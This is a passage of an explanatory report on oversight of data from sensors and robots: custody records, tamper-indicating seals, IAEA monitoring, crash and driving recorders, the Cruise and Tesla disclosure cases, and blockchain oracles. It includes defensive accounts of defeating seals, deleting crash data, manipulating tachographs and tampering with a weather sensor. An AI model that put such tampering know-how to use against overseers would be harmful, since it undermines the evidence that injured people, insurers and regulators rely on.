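|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 15:10 | Removed from the robot in bay B, to preserve its log | Ruiz, insurer's technician | 4471 applied | None |
| Monday 16:00 | Locked in a cabinet in the operator's office, to await a courier | From Ruiz to Berg, operator's site manager | 4471 intact | None |
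| Wednesday 11:30 | Delivered to the laboratory, for copying | From the courier to Okafor, evidence custodian | 4471 intact | None |
| Wednesday 13:00 | Opened and copied | From Okafor to Lin, examiner | 4471 cut | Computed and emailed to both parties |
| Wednesday 16:20 | Returned to storage | From Lin to Okafor | 4502 applied | Matches |

Nobody recorded the handover from Berg to the courier, so for 43 and a half hours the record doesn't show who had the module or where it was. It may have stayed in the cabinet until Wednesday morning and Berg forgot to sign, or someone may have opened the package on Tuesday and altered the data or substituted another module. The intact seal favours the harmless explanation, but how strongly depends on how hard that type of seal is to defeat without leaving traces. The hash can't show whether the data changed during the gap, because Lin computed it afterwards.

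The gap would have mattered much less if Ruiz had hashed the module's contents in the aisle and sent the hash to the insurer. If the hash matched on Wednesday, the insurer could have confirmed that the data were unchanged, whoever had held the package. With a mismatch, the insurer would still have needed the missing signature to help identify who changed the data.

The robot's own log may also help. If its recorder sent a hash-chain value to the insurer at 14:03, the laboratory can check every log entry up to that point despite the gap in custody, but not video that the hash chain doesn't cover. Berg and the courier can still give statements about the handover, but only from memory, and the module may lose its value in court because the chain of custody is broken.

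The record also starts 68 minutes after the accident. The module was in the operator's robot until 15:10, and even a perfect custody record couldn't show what happened to it there.

Incomplete records are common. In a 2021 survey of 1,443 people who handle evidence, mostly in US law enforcement and forensic laboratories, 96 percent told NIST's committee that their organisation tracked the chain of custody, but only 66 percent said it recorded why an item moved. Court agency staff made up 5 percent of respondents but 54 percent of those whose organisation didn't track custody. A module's custody record could therefore be complete only until the module reaches court.

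### Numbered and electronic seals

*Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) argues that a seal's effectiveness depends critically on its "use protocol", which includes the procedures for buying, storing, installing and inspecting the seal, keeping records, and training inspectors.

Ruiz writes down a seal's number, 4471, when applying it, and Okafor later checks that the package still carries an undamaged seal with that number. The list of numbers has to be out of reach of whoever holds the package. IranWire reports that the metal seals on the memory compartments of the IAEA's cameras in Iran have unique markings on the inside as well as a serial number on the outside, and that inspectors record the markings beforehand. IAEA headquarters later examines the returned seals to make sure that they are the originals and that nobody has interfered with them.

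An electronic seal can report an opening when it happens. The IAEA's Remote Monitored Sealing Array uses a loop of optical fibre and sends secure radio messages about its own condition and any unauthorised opening of the loop. This tells an overseer roughly when someone opened the container, which a torn strip can't show. If the radio link fails, the overseer has the same difficulty as when a robot's recorder misses a heartbeat.

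Published tests of seals have been discouraging. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) assessed 198 seals in addition to those in an earlier study. They ranged from cheap and simple to expensive and high-tech, and many were in critical use. The Los Alamos National Laboratory team defeated every seal quickly with low-tech methods. Price was a poor guide to effectiveness, and high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many low-tech ones. Simple changes to a seal or how it was used could often improve it greatly, but users almost never made them.

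These tests are more than 20 years old, and a specialist team is more skilled than most warehouse employees. The results don't establish the probability that someone opened SM-208's package, but they suggest that an "intact" entry in the record isn't enough by itself to rule out tampering over nearly two days.

Johnston also describes an "anti-evidence" seal, which stores a secret when someone installs it and erases the secret when the container is opened, much as a tamper-responding enclosure erases its keys. An ordinary seal has to preserve the sign of an opening until the next inspection, and an intruder may be able to hide that sign. One anti-evidence prototype, with parts costing less than $8, generates a value that changes unpredictably over time and displays it only on opening. An inspector who never looked wouldn't know the right value, so the value can also be used to check that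 the inspection took place.

### Sensors in the inspected party's building

Nuclear safeguards are the most mature example of an overseer keeping its instruments on the inspected party's premises. Around 2016, the IAEA was collecting data from over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and had more than 23,000 seals in place. In 2021, its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals, by the agency's own count.

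Inspectors are usually absent, so the equipment has to run unattended. *Containment and Surveillance* (2008) gives the example of a three-month absence and requires that any falsified data be recognisable. The agency's newer cameras have tamper-indicating housings.

Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, advise the IAEA to treat a plant's operator or host state as a potential adversary when sharing instruments with it. The IAEA should assume that this partner knows everything about the system except the passwords and the secret or private keys. The partner can probably obtain a copy of the equipment to practise on, and it has complete physical access to everything outside the sealed enclosures, including the cables. This adversary is far stronger than the one Intel or AMD assumes for a server, and much more like a robot's operator.

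The design therefore depends on the agency keeping control of the keys and of everything that can use them:

- The system must authenticate the data, including when the sensor took them, before the partner could alter them.
- Sensors and cables stay inside tamper-indicating enclosures. The partner can't open them without the IAEA present.
- The IAEA approves and installs every update.
- The operator makes its declaration before it sees the shared measurements. Every measurement has some error, and an operator that knew the reading could adjust its declaration to take advantage of that error.

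An insurer could copy the last rule by requiring the operator to report crate 17's weight before seeing the reading from the scale in bay B. The other rules are more burdensome. If a sealed instrument fails, the plant may have to wait for an inspector, and adding authentication to a finished design is expensive or even impossible. Tolk and Zendel acknowledge that partners often ask why the agency doesn't trust them. They answer that such trust would in many cases let partners alter the equipment or the data, so the agency's conclusions would no longer be independent. Without these protections, the agency couldn't know whether anyone had ever tried to tamper with the equipment.

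*An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) discusses a case close to the crate robot, a plant that seals spent nuclear fuel in canisters for burial. The plant's cranes and automated guided vehicles already produce data on mass and movement, and inspectors could follow each canister by matching the two. Nobody can verify the fuel again after burial, so the record has to be correct before then.

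To get the data, inspectors could use the Enhanced Data Authentication System, which branches an instrument's signal as close to the sensor as possible. The operator keeps its own data stream, and the inspectors get an authenticated, byte-for-byte copy. Sandia National Laboratories developed the system and has field-tested it at Springfields in the United Kingdom, but its use at a burial plant is still a proposal. On the crate robot, a similar branch beside the wheel encoders could give the insurer a copy that the robot's software had never handled, although the encoders would still belong to the operator.

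Inspectors can't check recordings that the host keeps, even if the recordings are sealed. UN News' *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme* (2021) reports that in September 2021 the IAEA and Iran agreed to put new memory cards into cameras at Iranian nuclear sites and keep the existing cards in Iran under seal. The seals could later reveal interference, but inspectors couldn't see what the cameras had recorded until they received the cards. The host can also remove the instrument, which leaves a gap in the record that a new instrument can't fill. Iran Watch's *IAEA and Iran Reach Agreement on Replacing Surveillance Cameras at Karaj Facility* (2021) reproduces a December agreement to replace cameras missing from a workshop that made centrifuge parts.

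Operators of robots and vehicles can withhold data, so an insurer should have copies of the sensor readings sent out of the warehouse as the sensors record them.

### The eyeWitness to Atrocities app

Safeguards inspectors can install their cameras in advance. Investigators of war crimes often reach the scene late, if at all, and depend on what local people filmed with their phones. The International Bar Association, a worldwide organisation of lawyers, began a project in 2011 to make such footage usable in court. According to TRIAL International's *The smartphone app capturing the worst atrocities* (2019), developing the eyeWitness to Atrocities app took four years of research. The association launched the app, which runs on Android phones, in 2015. It works as follows:

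1. The user takes a photo, video or audio recording inside the app. The app adds the time and place, which the user can't edit.
2. The app computes a hash of the file at the moment of capture.
3. It encrypts the file and keeps it out of the phone's gallery, which protects the user if someone searches the phone.
4. The user uploads the file to a server run by LexisNexis, a legal information company, and can share it only after that. The system computes a second hash and compares it with the first.
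5. The server keeps an encrypted master copy, and the system records who opens the file and when.

The copy on the server makes this a custody system because a court can compare any edited version that turns up later with a copy that the user couldn't change. Volunteer lawyers also review and catalogue the footage so that investigators can find it.

Matching hashes from the eyeWitness app can show only that a file did not change between capture and upload, and the check relies on the app to protect the first hash while the file is on the phone. It cannot show that a scene was genuine. The International Bar Association's *Ukrainian court cases rely on footage captured with the IBA-founded eyeWitness* therefore describes the check too broadly when it treats matching hashes as confirmation that nobody has tampered with the content in any way.

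In 2018, a mobile military court in Kalehe, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, became the first court to admit images from the app. It tried two members of the FDLR, a Rwandan militia, for crimes against humanity and war crimes, and convicted both. According to *Mass atrocities?*, an article on the website Justice Info, the footage documented a visit by lawyers to a mass grave. The images therefore recorded only physical traces of the crimes.

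How much weight the judges gave this footage is unclear. *Mass atrocities?*, published the following year, could not explain how the images had contributed to the conviction because the full written judgment was still unavailable. Wendy Betts, then the director of eyeWitness, told TRIAL International that footage can't stand alone in a trial but had been "a real game-changer" in this one. Lawyers who took part in the case wrote more cautiously in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, that photos and videos could be crucial but would never be enough alone. Betts and the lawyers had all worked on the project or the case, and their opinions aren't evidence of what persuaded the judges.

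The same lawyers warn that any party may ask for documents explaining how the software works, and that evidence may become inadmissible if nobody can provide them. The defence also needs enough technical knowledge to question the footage. The president of the International Bar Association praised the app for producing evidence that "cannot be altered or challenged". The lawyers' position is sounder, because a custody record is of little use to a court if the other side can't test it.

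In three of the four Ukrainian cases, claimants sought compensation in the Commercial Court of Kharkiv for damage to non-residential buildings. In the fourth, before the Kharkiv District Administrative Court, a business challenged a tax decision, arguing that a bombing had destroyed its financial documents and computers and delayed its filing. The International Bar Association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities marks ten years of capturing evidence* (2025) dates all four cases to 2022. The association presents the footage as strengthening the cases, but it doesn't report how the judges assessed the images or whether they would have reached the same decisions without them.

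By June 2025, users had captured more than 85,000 recordings, and eyeWitness had submitted over 104 legal dossiers to international bodies. The association's ten-year summary names only five court cases, including Kalehe. A dispute over crate 17 would resemble the Kharkiv compensation claims more than a war crimes trial, so an insurer would learn more from the reasoning in those judgments than from the number of files on the server.

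## Data recorders in vehicles and robots

The legally regulated recorders in road vehicles are the closest existing models for a recorder in the crate robot. An event data recorder saves a few seconds of driving data when a car crashes. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records when software, rather than a person, was driving. A tachograph records how long a truck driver drives and rests, and its designers had to plan for owners who want to cheat.

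| | US event data recorder | UN event data recorder | UN automated-driving storage (DSSAD) | EU smart tachograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Speed change of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or a restraint such as an airbag firing | Similar, or a pedestrian-protection system firing | Switching automated driving on or off, other listed events, collisions | None, because it records continuously |
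| Contents | Speed, accelerator, brake, seat belts, airbags | Similar | Time-stamped events, plus sensor data and images around a collision | Driving and rest times, speed, distance, positions, faults |
| Retention | Locked after an airbag fires, otherwise open to overwriting | Similar, with room for at least three events | Oldest entries overwritten first under the lane-keeping rule | About a year in the recorder |
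| Protection against alteration | Against overwriting only | Against overwriting, with more protection under EU law | Anti-tampering design | Encrypted sensor link, signed downloads, seals, inspections |
| Right of access | Owner or lessee, and others under listed exceptions | Left to national or regional law | Through a publicly standardised interface | Drivers, companies, workshops and inspectors, each with their own type of card |

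### Crash recorders

US law regulates event data recorders in cars but doesn't require manufacturers to install them. A safety group estimates that over 99 percent of vehicles have one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, last amended the rule in May 2026. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), most recorders still only have to store the last five seconds before a crash at two readings a second, or about ten speed values. The new requirement is 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or about 200 values. It applies to a quarter of each large manufacturer's equipped vehicles from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031.

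At 50 km/h, a car travels about seven metres between readings at the old rate and 1.4 metres at the new one. A driver could briefly press the wrong pedal between two readings at the old rate, and the record would not show it. NHTSA also found that a five-second record often missed the cause of a crash at an intersection. A 20-second record can cover up to 95 percent of the stages of crossing an intersection, including a rolling stop or a run red light.

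The new requirement was originally due in 2027. Manufacturers objected that it needs more memory and more backup power, because the recorder must move 20 seconds of data from temporary to permanent memory even if the crash cuts the power. NHTSA estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle, but it delayed the requirement partly because manufacturers might otherwise switch off their recorders, which are legally optional.

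The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries outside Europe also apply. Its *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) covers event data recorders in cars and vans and excludes the vehicle's identification number, location, date and time from the record. The US list of required data also omits them. This protects drivers' privacy, but an overseer who receives only the file can't tell which car or which day it describes. The investigator who downloads the file has to establish the car and date through custody records.

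Both rules provide a count of how many times somebody has switched the vehicle on. The recorder stores the count at the crash, and the download includes the current count. If the counts are 4,210 and 4,211, somebody has switched the car on once since the crash, perhaps only to download the data. If the second count is 4,260, the overseer should ask who used the car and whether a later event could have overwritten any of the data.

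The trigger can also miss a serious accident. Suppose a 2,000-kilogram car travelling at 30 km/h hits a 70-kilogram pedestrian and carries the pedestrian along. By conservation of momentum, the car slows by

30 × 70 / 2,070 ≈ 1 km/h

Very hard braking would reduce the speed by about another 5 km/h within 150 milliseconds, and the total would still be below the 8 km/h threshold. The UN rule partly closes this gap. If a car has a safety system that deploys to protect pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, its activation must trigger a recording. A warehouse robot that drops a crate or crushes a worker's foot might not trigger a recorder designed for car crashes.

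The American rule protects the data from overwriting and crash damage, but not from deliberate changes. A group from the engineering association IEEE told NHTSA that outsiders could use a car's diagnostic port to obtain or delete crash data, and asked the agency to adopt IEEE 1616.1, a standard that would lock the data with encrypted digital keys. NHTSA declined because the request was outside the scope of that rulemaking. In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires event data recorders generally to be protected against manipulation, and another EU regulation adds requirements on such protection to the UN rule for heavy vehicles.

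In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives ownership of the data to the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else needs an exception, such as the owner's consent or a court order, to access them. Manufacturers must make a retrieval tool or method commercially available, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, so an investigator with permission can read the file without the manufacturer's help. The UN rule leaves retrieval to national or regional law. If a legislature copied the American ownership rule for warehouse robots, the data on crate 17 would belong to the operator, which may have the strongest reason to get rid of them.

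### Recording who was driving

Under the UN rule, an event data recorder logs whether somebody pressed the brake pedal. It doesn't reliably show whether a person or a program was in control, which is often the main question after a crash involving an automated car. The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) is meant to record that.

*UN Regulation No. 157* was the first UNECE regulation to require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The DSSAD must record when somebody activates or deactivates the lane-keeping system, when the system prompts the driver to take over, and when it starts an emergency manoeuvre. The regulation also requires adequate protection against manipulation, including erasure, but leaves the choice of method largely to the manufacturer.

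In June 2026, a UN forum adopted much broader rules for automated driving. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, and every vehicle must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) whose safety-relevant data are available for oversight. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), which gives technical advice to the British government, describes the same two purposes, performance monitoring and incident investigation.

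According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the recorder stores time-stamped events, such as the system being activated or leaving the conditions it was designed for, and continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around a collision. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in spring 2026 the responsible working group agreed to make images mandatory too, from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. Images can show a pedestrian whom the software failed to recognise and who would therefore be missing from a list of detected objects.

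Industry has objected to the volume of data. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the European vehicle suppliers' association, warns that excessive retention would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle designs. For trucks, OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) argues that three of the existing triggers, including sudden deceleration, are unreliable signs of a crash. The argument about triggers seems stronger than the one about cost. If a recorder saves data every time a truck brakes hard, it either needs far more storage or must discard records that an investigator may want months later.

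According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, DSSAD data must be readily available through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the data are stored in the vehicle or elsewhere. In vehicles with manual controls, the display must also show when somebody switched the automated system on or off, although data protection rules may restrict access to the exact times. Because a standard interface doesn't give anyone a right to the data, an injured person could still need the manufacturer's cooperation to get them.

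These rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects it to take effect in January 2027. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the agreement behind that regulation, but the forum adopted an identical set of rules under a second agreement. A US vote in favour under the second agreement only obliges NHTSA to start a separate rulemaking to consider the requirements.

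### The tachograph and the motivated cheat

EU law limits how long truck and bus drivers may drive without rest. Drivers and their companies can both earn more by exceeding the limit, and the company owns the vehicle and can work on it unobserved. The tachograph, which records driving time, therefore has to withstand tampering by almost the same adversary as a recorder in the crate robot.

The sensor usually sits on the gearbox and measures the vehicle's motion. An approved workshop pairs it with the recorder in the cab, setting up secret keys between the two. The sensor then sends encrypted data that the recorder can authenticate, so a substitute sensor without the right keys fails authentication. This protects the cable, which SensorGuard-RV's designers had to assume was safe. Numbered seals cover the connection to the gearbox, and an approved workshop must inspect the whole installation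 at least every two years. The technical rules on EUR-Lex cover construction, installation, inspection and repair.

Encryption can't protect the motion that the sensor measures, so the smart tachograph compares the sensor's readings with other data, including positions from a satellite receiver. If the gearbox sensor indicates that the truck is parked while the satellite data shows it moving along a motorway, the tachograph records a motion conflict, which gives an inspector a reason to investigate. The first version, introduced in 2019, also stored the truck's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of accumulated driving.

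The second version of the smart tachograph began to appear in new trucks in August 2023. It authenticates Galileo's navigation messages, which makes it harder to support a false gearbox reading with a false position. It also records border crossings automatically and lets drivers record where they load and unload. Inspectors can compare these records with outside evidence, such as delivery notes or toll records.

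Inspectors can read a small set of data from a truck over a short-range radio link as it drives past, including sensor faults and recent attempts to breach security. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799 Annex IC Appendix 14* limits this set to data that point to a possible infringement, and inspectors use the data to decide which vehicles to stop. They can't legally issue a fine based on the radio reading alone. That restriction is sensible, because a motion conflict may come from a faulty receiver as well as from fraud.

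Selecting trucks to stop by their radio readings makes it hard to estimate how common manipulation is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trucks on a road have manipulated tachographs, and inspectors stop 40 trucks and find 20 of the 50. The manipulation rate among stopped trucks is then 50 percent, compared with 5 percent for all trucks on the road. The rate among stopped trucks can also be lower than the true rate if the best manipulations cause no alarms. Inspectors would need to examine some trucks at random to find out how many manipulated tachographs the alarms miss.

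The system also relies on the workshop that pairs the sensor and applies the seals, which the truck company normally hires. A dishonest mechanic can undermine the system even if its cryptography is good, so member states have to approve and audit the workshops. An insurer that wanted a similar arrangement for the crate robot's wheel encoders could choose the technician itself.

### What Cruise showed the regulators

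On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. The car's cameras recorded the event, and Cruise had the video within hours.

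Cruise met officials from the San Francisco mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before these meetings. Cruise's representatives played the video or tried to, but didn't mention the dragging. They planned to "let the video speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing all of it clearly. Reporters received a version that ended when the car first stopped.

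The Department of Motor Vehicles gave a different account on 24 October, when it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said that the footage it saw had ended at the first stop, that it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and that it had received the full video only on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown the department the complete video on 3 October. Both sides may have described the meeting honestly if the connection failed before the video showed the dragging. Cruise's staff would have prevented the misunderstanding if they had also mentioned the dragging aloud.

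A bad connection can't explain Cruise's written reports. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, and Cruise's first reports left out the dragging. Three penalties followed in 2024:

- In June, the California Public Utilities Commission approved a settlement of $112,500 over incomplete information.
- In September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to report more about its operations.
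- In November, it agreed with federal prosecutors to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Prosecutors deferred the charge for three years.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive them. Cruise's later admission about the written report deserves more weight than the conclusion of a firm Cruise had hired, because the admission went against the company's interest. The admission doesn't establish what Cruise's representatives intended when they played the video.

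The fines and the settlement came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that General Motors had funded with billions. Losing its permits did Cruise far more damage, since it could no longer run driverless cars in San Francisco. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### The missing file in Benavides v. Tesla

The regulators in San Francisco knew that a video existed, but in a lawsuit over a crash in Florida, the parties disputed whether the manufacturer had the data.

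On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 100 km/h and hit a parked vehicle. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who had been standing next to the vehicle.

Forensic evidence at the 2025 trial indicated that the Tesla had packed its crash data, including video and Autopilot records, into a single file, sent this "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers within minutes, and then deleted its own copy. Police investigators and later the plaintiffs tried to get the Autopilot data, but Tesla maintained that it could not find the snapshot.

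The Autopilot computer had survived in police custody. The plaintiffs' experts obtained a forensic copy of its memory and gave it to a security researcher known online as greentheonly. The researcher recovered data from the crash and traces showing that the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla. Tesla then located the file on its own servers. Deleting a file often removes only the reference to it, and the content stays in memory until the computer reuses the space.

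Tesla's lawyers acknowledged that the company had handled the data clumsily but denied that it had hidden anything. Tesla said its employees had sincerely believed they didn't have the file. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had concealed it. The traces in the computer prove that the car sent the file, but they don't show who at Tesla knew about it, so they are consistent with both explanations.

Responsibility for the crash was a separate dispute. Tesla blamed McGee alone, because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had oversold what it could do. On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla one-third responsible. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

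The jury decided claims about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, so its verdict is not a finding that Tesla concealed evidence. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside, which left Tesla's challenge to the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

In both cases, the overseers had trouble getting the recording, and nobody needed to forge it. Cruise's video and Tesla's snapshot could both have carried valid signatures, and a hash chain would have confirmed that they were complete, but neither safeguard helps an overseer who doesn't receive the recording.

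Tamper-evident logs can still help if the vehicle notifies an outsider that a file exists. Suppose the crate robot sends the insurer a signed notice whenever it saves or uploads a crash file, with the file's name, length and hash. The operator could no longer plausibly deny having the file, and the insurer could check that a video it received hadn't been shortened. The operator could still refuse to hand over the file, so a contract could let the insurer assume the worst about any file it was notified of but never received.

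### Recorders for robots

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data, relevant internal state and, if possible, the reasons for the robot's decisions. Unlike a car's event data recorder, it wouldn't need a jolt to start saving data, so it could capture a robot ignoring a person who had fallen or setting a crate down in the wrong bay.

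Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues later published a draft open standard for social robots, which interact with people in places such as care homes. Under this draft, a record starts with facts about the robot and the people responsible for it, followed by a list of the data it will contain and then the time-stamped entries. An investigator can use the list to tell whether a camera failed to record or was never meant to.

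The same researchers staged robot accidents in which volunteers played the victims and witnesses, then investigated them using interviews and the recorder's data. These exercises tested whether an investigation could work, but they did not test whether the recorder could withstand a dishonest operator. In aviation, official investigators can take the flight recorder without the airline's consent. Investigators would need a similar legal power to take a warehouse robot's recorder, and few countries have an agency that investigates robot accidents this way.

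Winfield also led work on IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines levels of transparency for several groups, including accident investigators, so a buyer can specify how much a robot must record and explain. The standard is voluntary, but an insurer could require a particular level as a condition of cover.

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from 20 January 2027, is binding and comes closer to the crate robot's case. Machinery must collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate interventions in its safety-relevant software, and keep a log of these interventions and of new safety software versions for five years after each upload. If software performs a safety function, the machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions and keep them for one year.

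A log of software versions could show that the operator replaced the robot's obstacle detector the day before it hit a worker. It might contain nothing about crate 17, because a delivery to the wrong bay involves no safety decision. The regulation provides for the decision data only so that a manufacturer can show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine conforms. An injured worker or an insurer can't use that provision to demand the data, and would need a contract, another law or a court order before the year runs out.

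## Blockchain oracles for physical events

A contract that gives an insurer or buyer access to a robot's data can also be a program that acts on the data. A blockchain can store this program, usually called a smart contract, and the money it controls. Suppose the buyer of crate 17 locks $50,000 in one. If the crate reaches bay B by 15:00 on Monday, the program pays the shipper; otherwise, it refunds the buyer. Neither party can withdraw the money early or change the rule, so the shipper doesn't have to sue a buyer who refuses to pay.

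A program on a blockchain cannot find out for itself where a crate is, because many computers run the program separately and must all reach the same result. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that a request to an outside website could return different answers at different times, so the computers couldn't agree. Somebody therefore has to send the fact to the blockchain in a signed message. A service that does this is called an oracle.

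Nobody can quietly change the message once it is on the blockchain, but the blockchain can't verify that the message was true when it arrived. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (Caldarelli and Ornaghi, 2025) defines the oracle problem as the inability to know whether an oracle's information is authentic and unbiased. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) separates technical causes of failure, such as bugs and tampering, from social ones, such as an oracle manager with competing interests. For crate 17, a badly calibrated scale would be a technical cause and a bribed warehouse clerk a social one. Financial programs on blockchains lost over $400 million in 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022.

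### One named source

The simplest oracle for crate 17 is the scale in bay B. The contract stores the scale's public key and pays when it receives a record with a valid signature, a time before 15:00 and a weight close to 212 kilograms. Anyone can deliver the record, because changing it would invalidate the signature.

The contract relies entirely on the scale and on whoever controls it. It also can't check whether the manufacturer has revoked the scale's certificate without another oracle. If the manufacturer revokes the certificate a week later, the shipper will already have been paid.

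Contracts that depended on a single thermometer appear to have failed in this way in April 2026. Users of the prediction market Polymarket could bet on the day's highest temperature in Paris, as measured by a Météo-France weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the station's readings jumped unexpectedly on the evenings of 6 and 15 April. On the 15th, they rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, after the day had already begun to cool. Bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, with each day's total more than double the usual amount. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one trader bet $119, made a profit of $21,398 and later deleted the account.

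Météo-France told DL News that it had filed a police complaint about tampering, based on physical findings at one instrument and an analysis of the sensor data. The complaint is an allegation, and the winning bets don't prove who was responsible. From 19 April, Polymarket replaced the suspect instrument's readings with those from Le Bourget, another Paris airport, but each contract still depended on one station.

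Ruben Hallali, whose company certifies parametric insurance at the airport, was among those who reported the anomaly. Much like the contract for crate 17, such a policy pays out when a measurement crosses a threshold, without proof of loss. Hallali noticed the readings because he was watching the station closely and knew how the weather normally behaves, but a contract that checks only a signature and a threshold would have accepted them.

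Kalshi, a competing prediction market, settles some of its weather contracts on data from The Weather Company. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, says people have very little control over the weather, which should make insider trading harder. The Paris case suggests they may be able to influence a thermometer's reading more easily. Still, a named company can investigate an odd reading and has a reputation to lose, unlike a sensor identified only by its key.

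### A committee and its median

Chainlink, the largest oracle provider, tries to avoid dependence on one reporter. Its main product is price data. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Is Not Enough*, put its share at 68 percent of the total value that oracle services secured in May 2025. Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues (2021), in *Chainlink Off-chain Reporting Protocol*, describe how a committee of computers, called nodes, produces each value. Applied to the weight of crate 17, the procedure would be:

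1. One node, the current leader, asks all the others for the weight.
2. Each node gets the weight from its own source, signs it and sends it to the leader.
3. The leader waits for enough answers, sorts them and puts them in a report.
4. The other nodes check the signatures and whether a new report is due. If so, they sign the report.
5. A node sends the report to the blockchain, where a program checks the signatures and stores the median, the middle value in the sorted list.

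If at most *f* nodes report false values and the list contains 2*f* + 1 reports, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest reports. If the median were higher than every honest report, it and the *f* values above it would all be false, giving *f* + 1 false reports when at most *f* are possible. The same argument rules out a median below every honest report.

With seven reporters, *f* is three. In the following invented cases, honest nodes report between 211 and 213 kilograms.

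| Case | Seven reports in order, in kilograms | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Three false reports, all too low | 0, 0, 0, 211, 212, 212, 213 | 211 |
| Three false reports, all too high | 211, 212, 212, 213, 900, 900, 900 | 213 |
| Three false reports on both sides | 0, 211, 212, 212, 213, 900, 900 | 212 |
| Four false reports, all too low | 0, 0, 0, 0, 212, 212, 213 | 0 |

An average would be much less robust, because a cheat could move it any distance with a single absurd report. In the top row, the average would be 121 kilograms. Zhai and colleagues found such absurd reports in Chainlink's records. In one list, the median was unaffected even though two nodes gave the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, as about $27 billion. All the other nodes reported between $3,862 and $3,892.

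Chainlink needs ten nodes to tolerate three faulty ones. Three faulty nodes might never answer, so the leader has to be able to go ahead after seven answers. If the three missing nodes are honest but slow, three of the seven answers could be false, but the four honest answers would still be a majority, so the guarantee would hold. Breidenbach and colleagues therefore assume 3*f* + 1 nodes in total, where *f* is the number of faulty nodes to tolerate.

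The guarantee is weaker when honest nodes disagree more. Zhai and colleagues found that, at one moment of market turmoil, apparently honest reports of ether's price ranged from $3,076.76 to $3,510.31, a spread of 13.13 percent. In simulations on past data, they found that dishonest nodes could have moved the stored price by up to 8.47 percent without breaking the guarantee, and they reported this to Chainlink. Working scales in one warehouse should agree much more closely than crypto exchanges do in a crash.

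Disagreement among honest nodes matters more for yes-or-no questions. If the nodes report 1 for "crate 17 arrived" and 0 for "it didn't", the median is the majority's answer. Three dishonest nodes out of seven can't change it as long as all the honest nodes agree. But if one honest node relies on a camera that recorded the crate and another on a log that has no record of it, the honest reports range from 0 to 1, and either answer satisfies the guarantee that the median stays within that range.

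### Seven reports of one reading

The guarantee also doesn't cover where the nodes get their information. Suppose all seven nodes read the scale in bay B, which shows 212 because somebody has put sand on it. All seven accurately report 212, so the median is 212 and the contract pays for a crate that never arrived.

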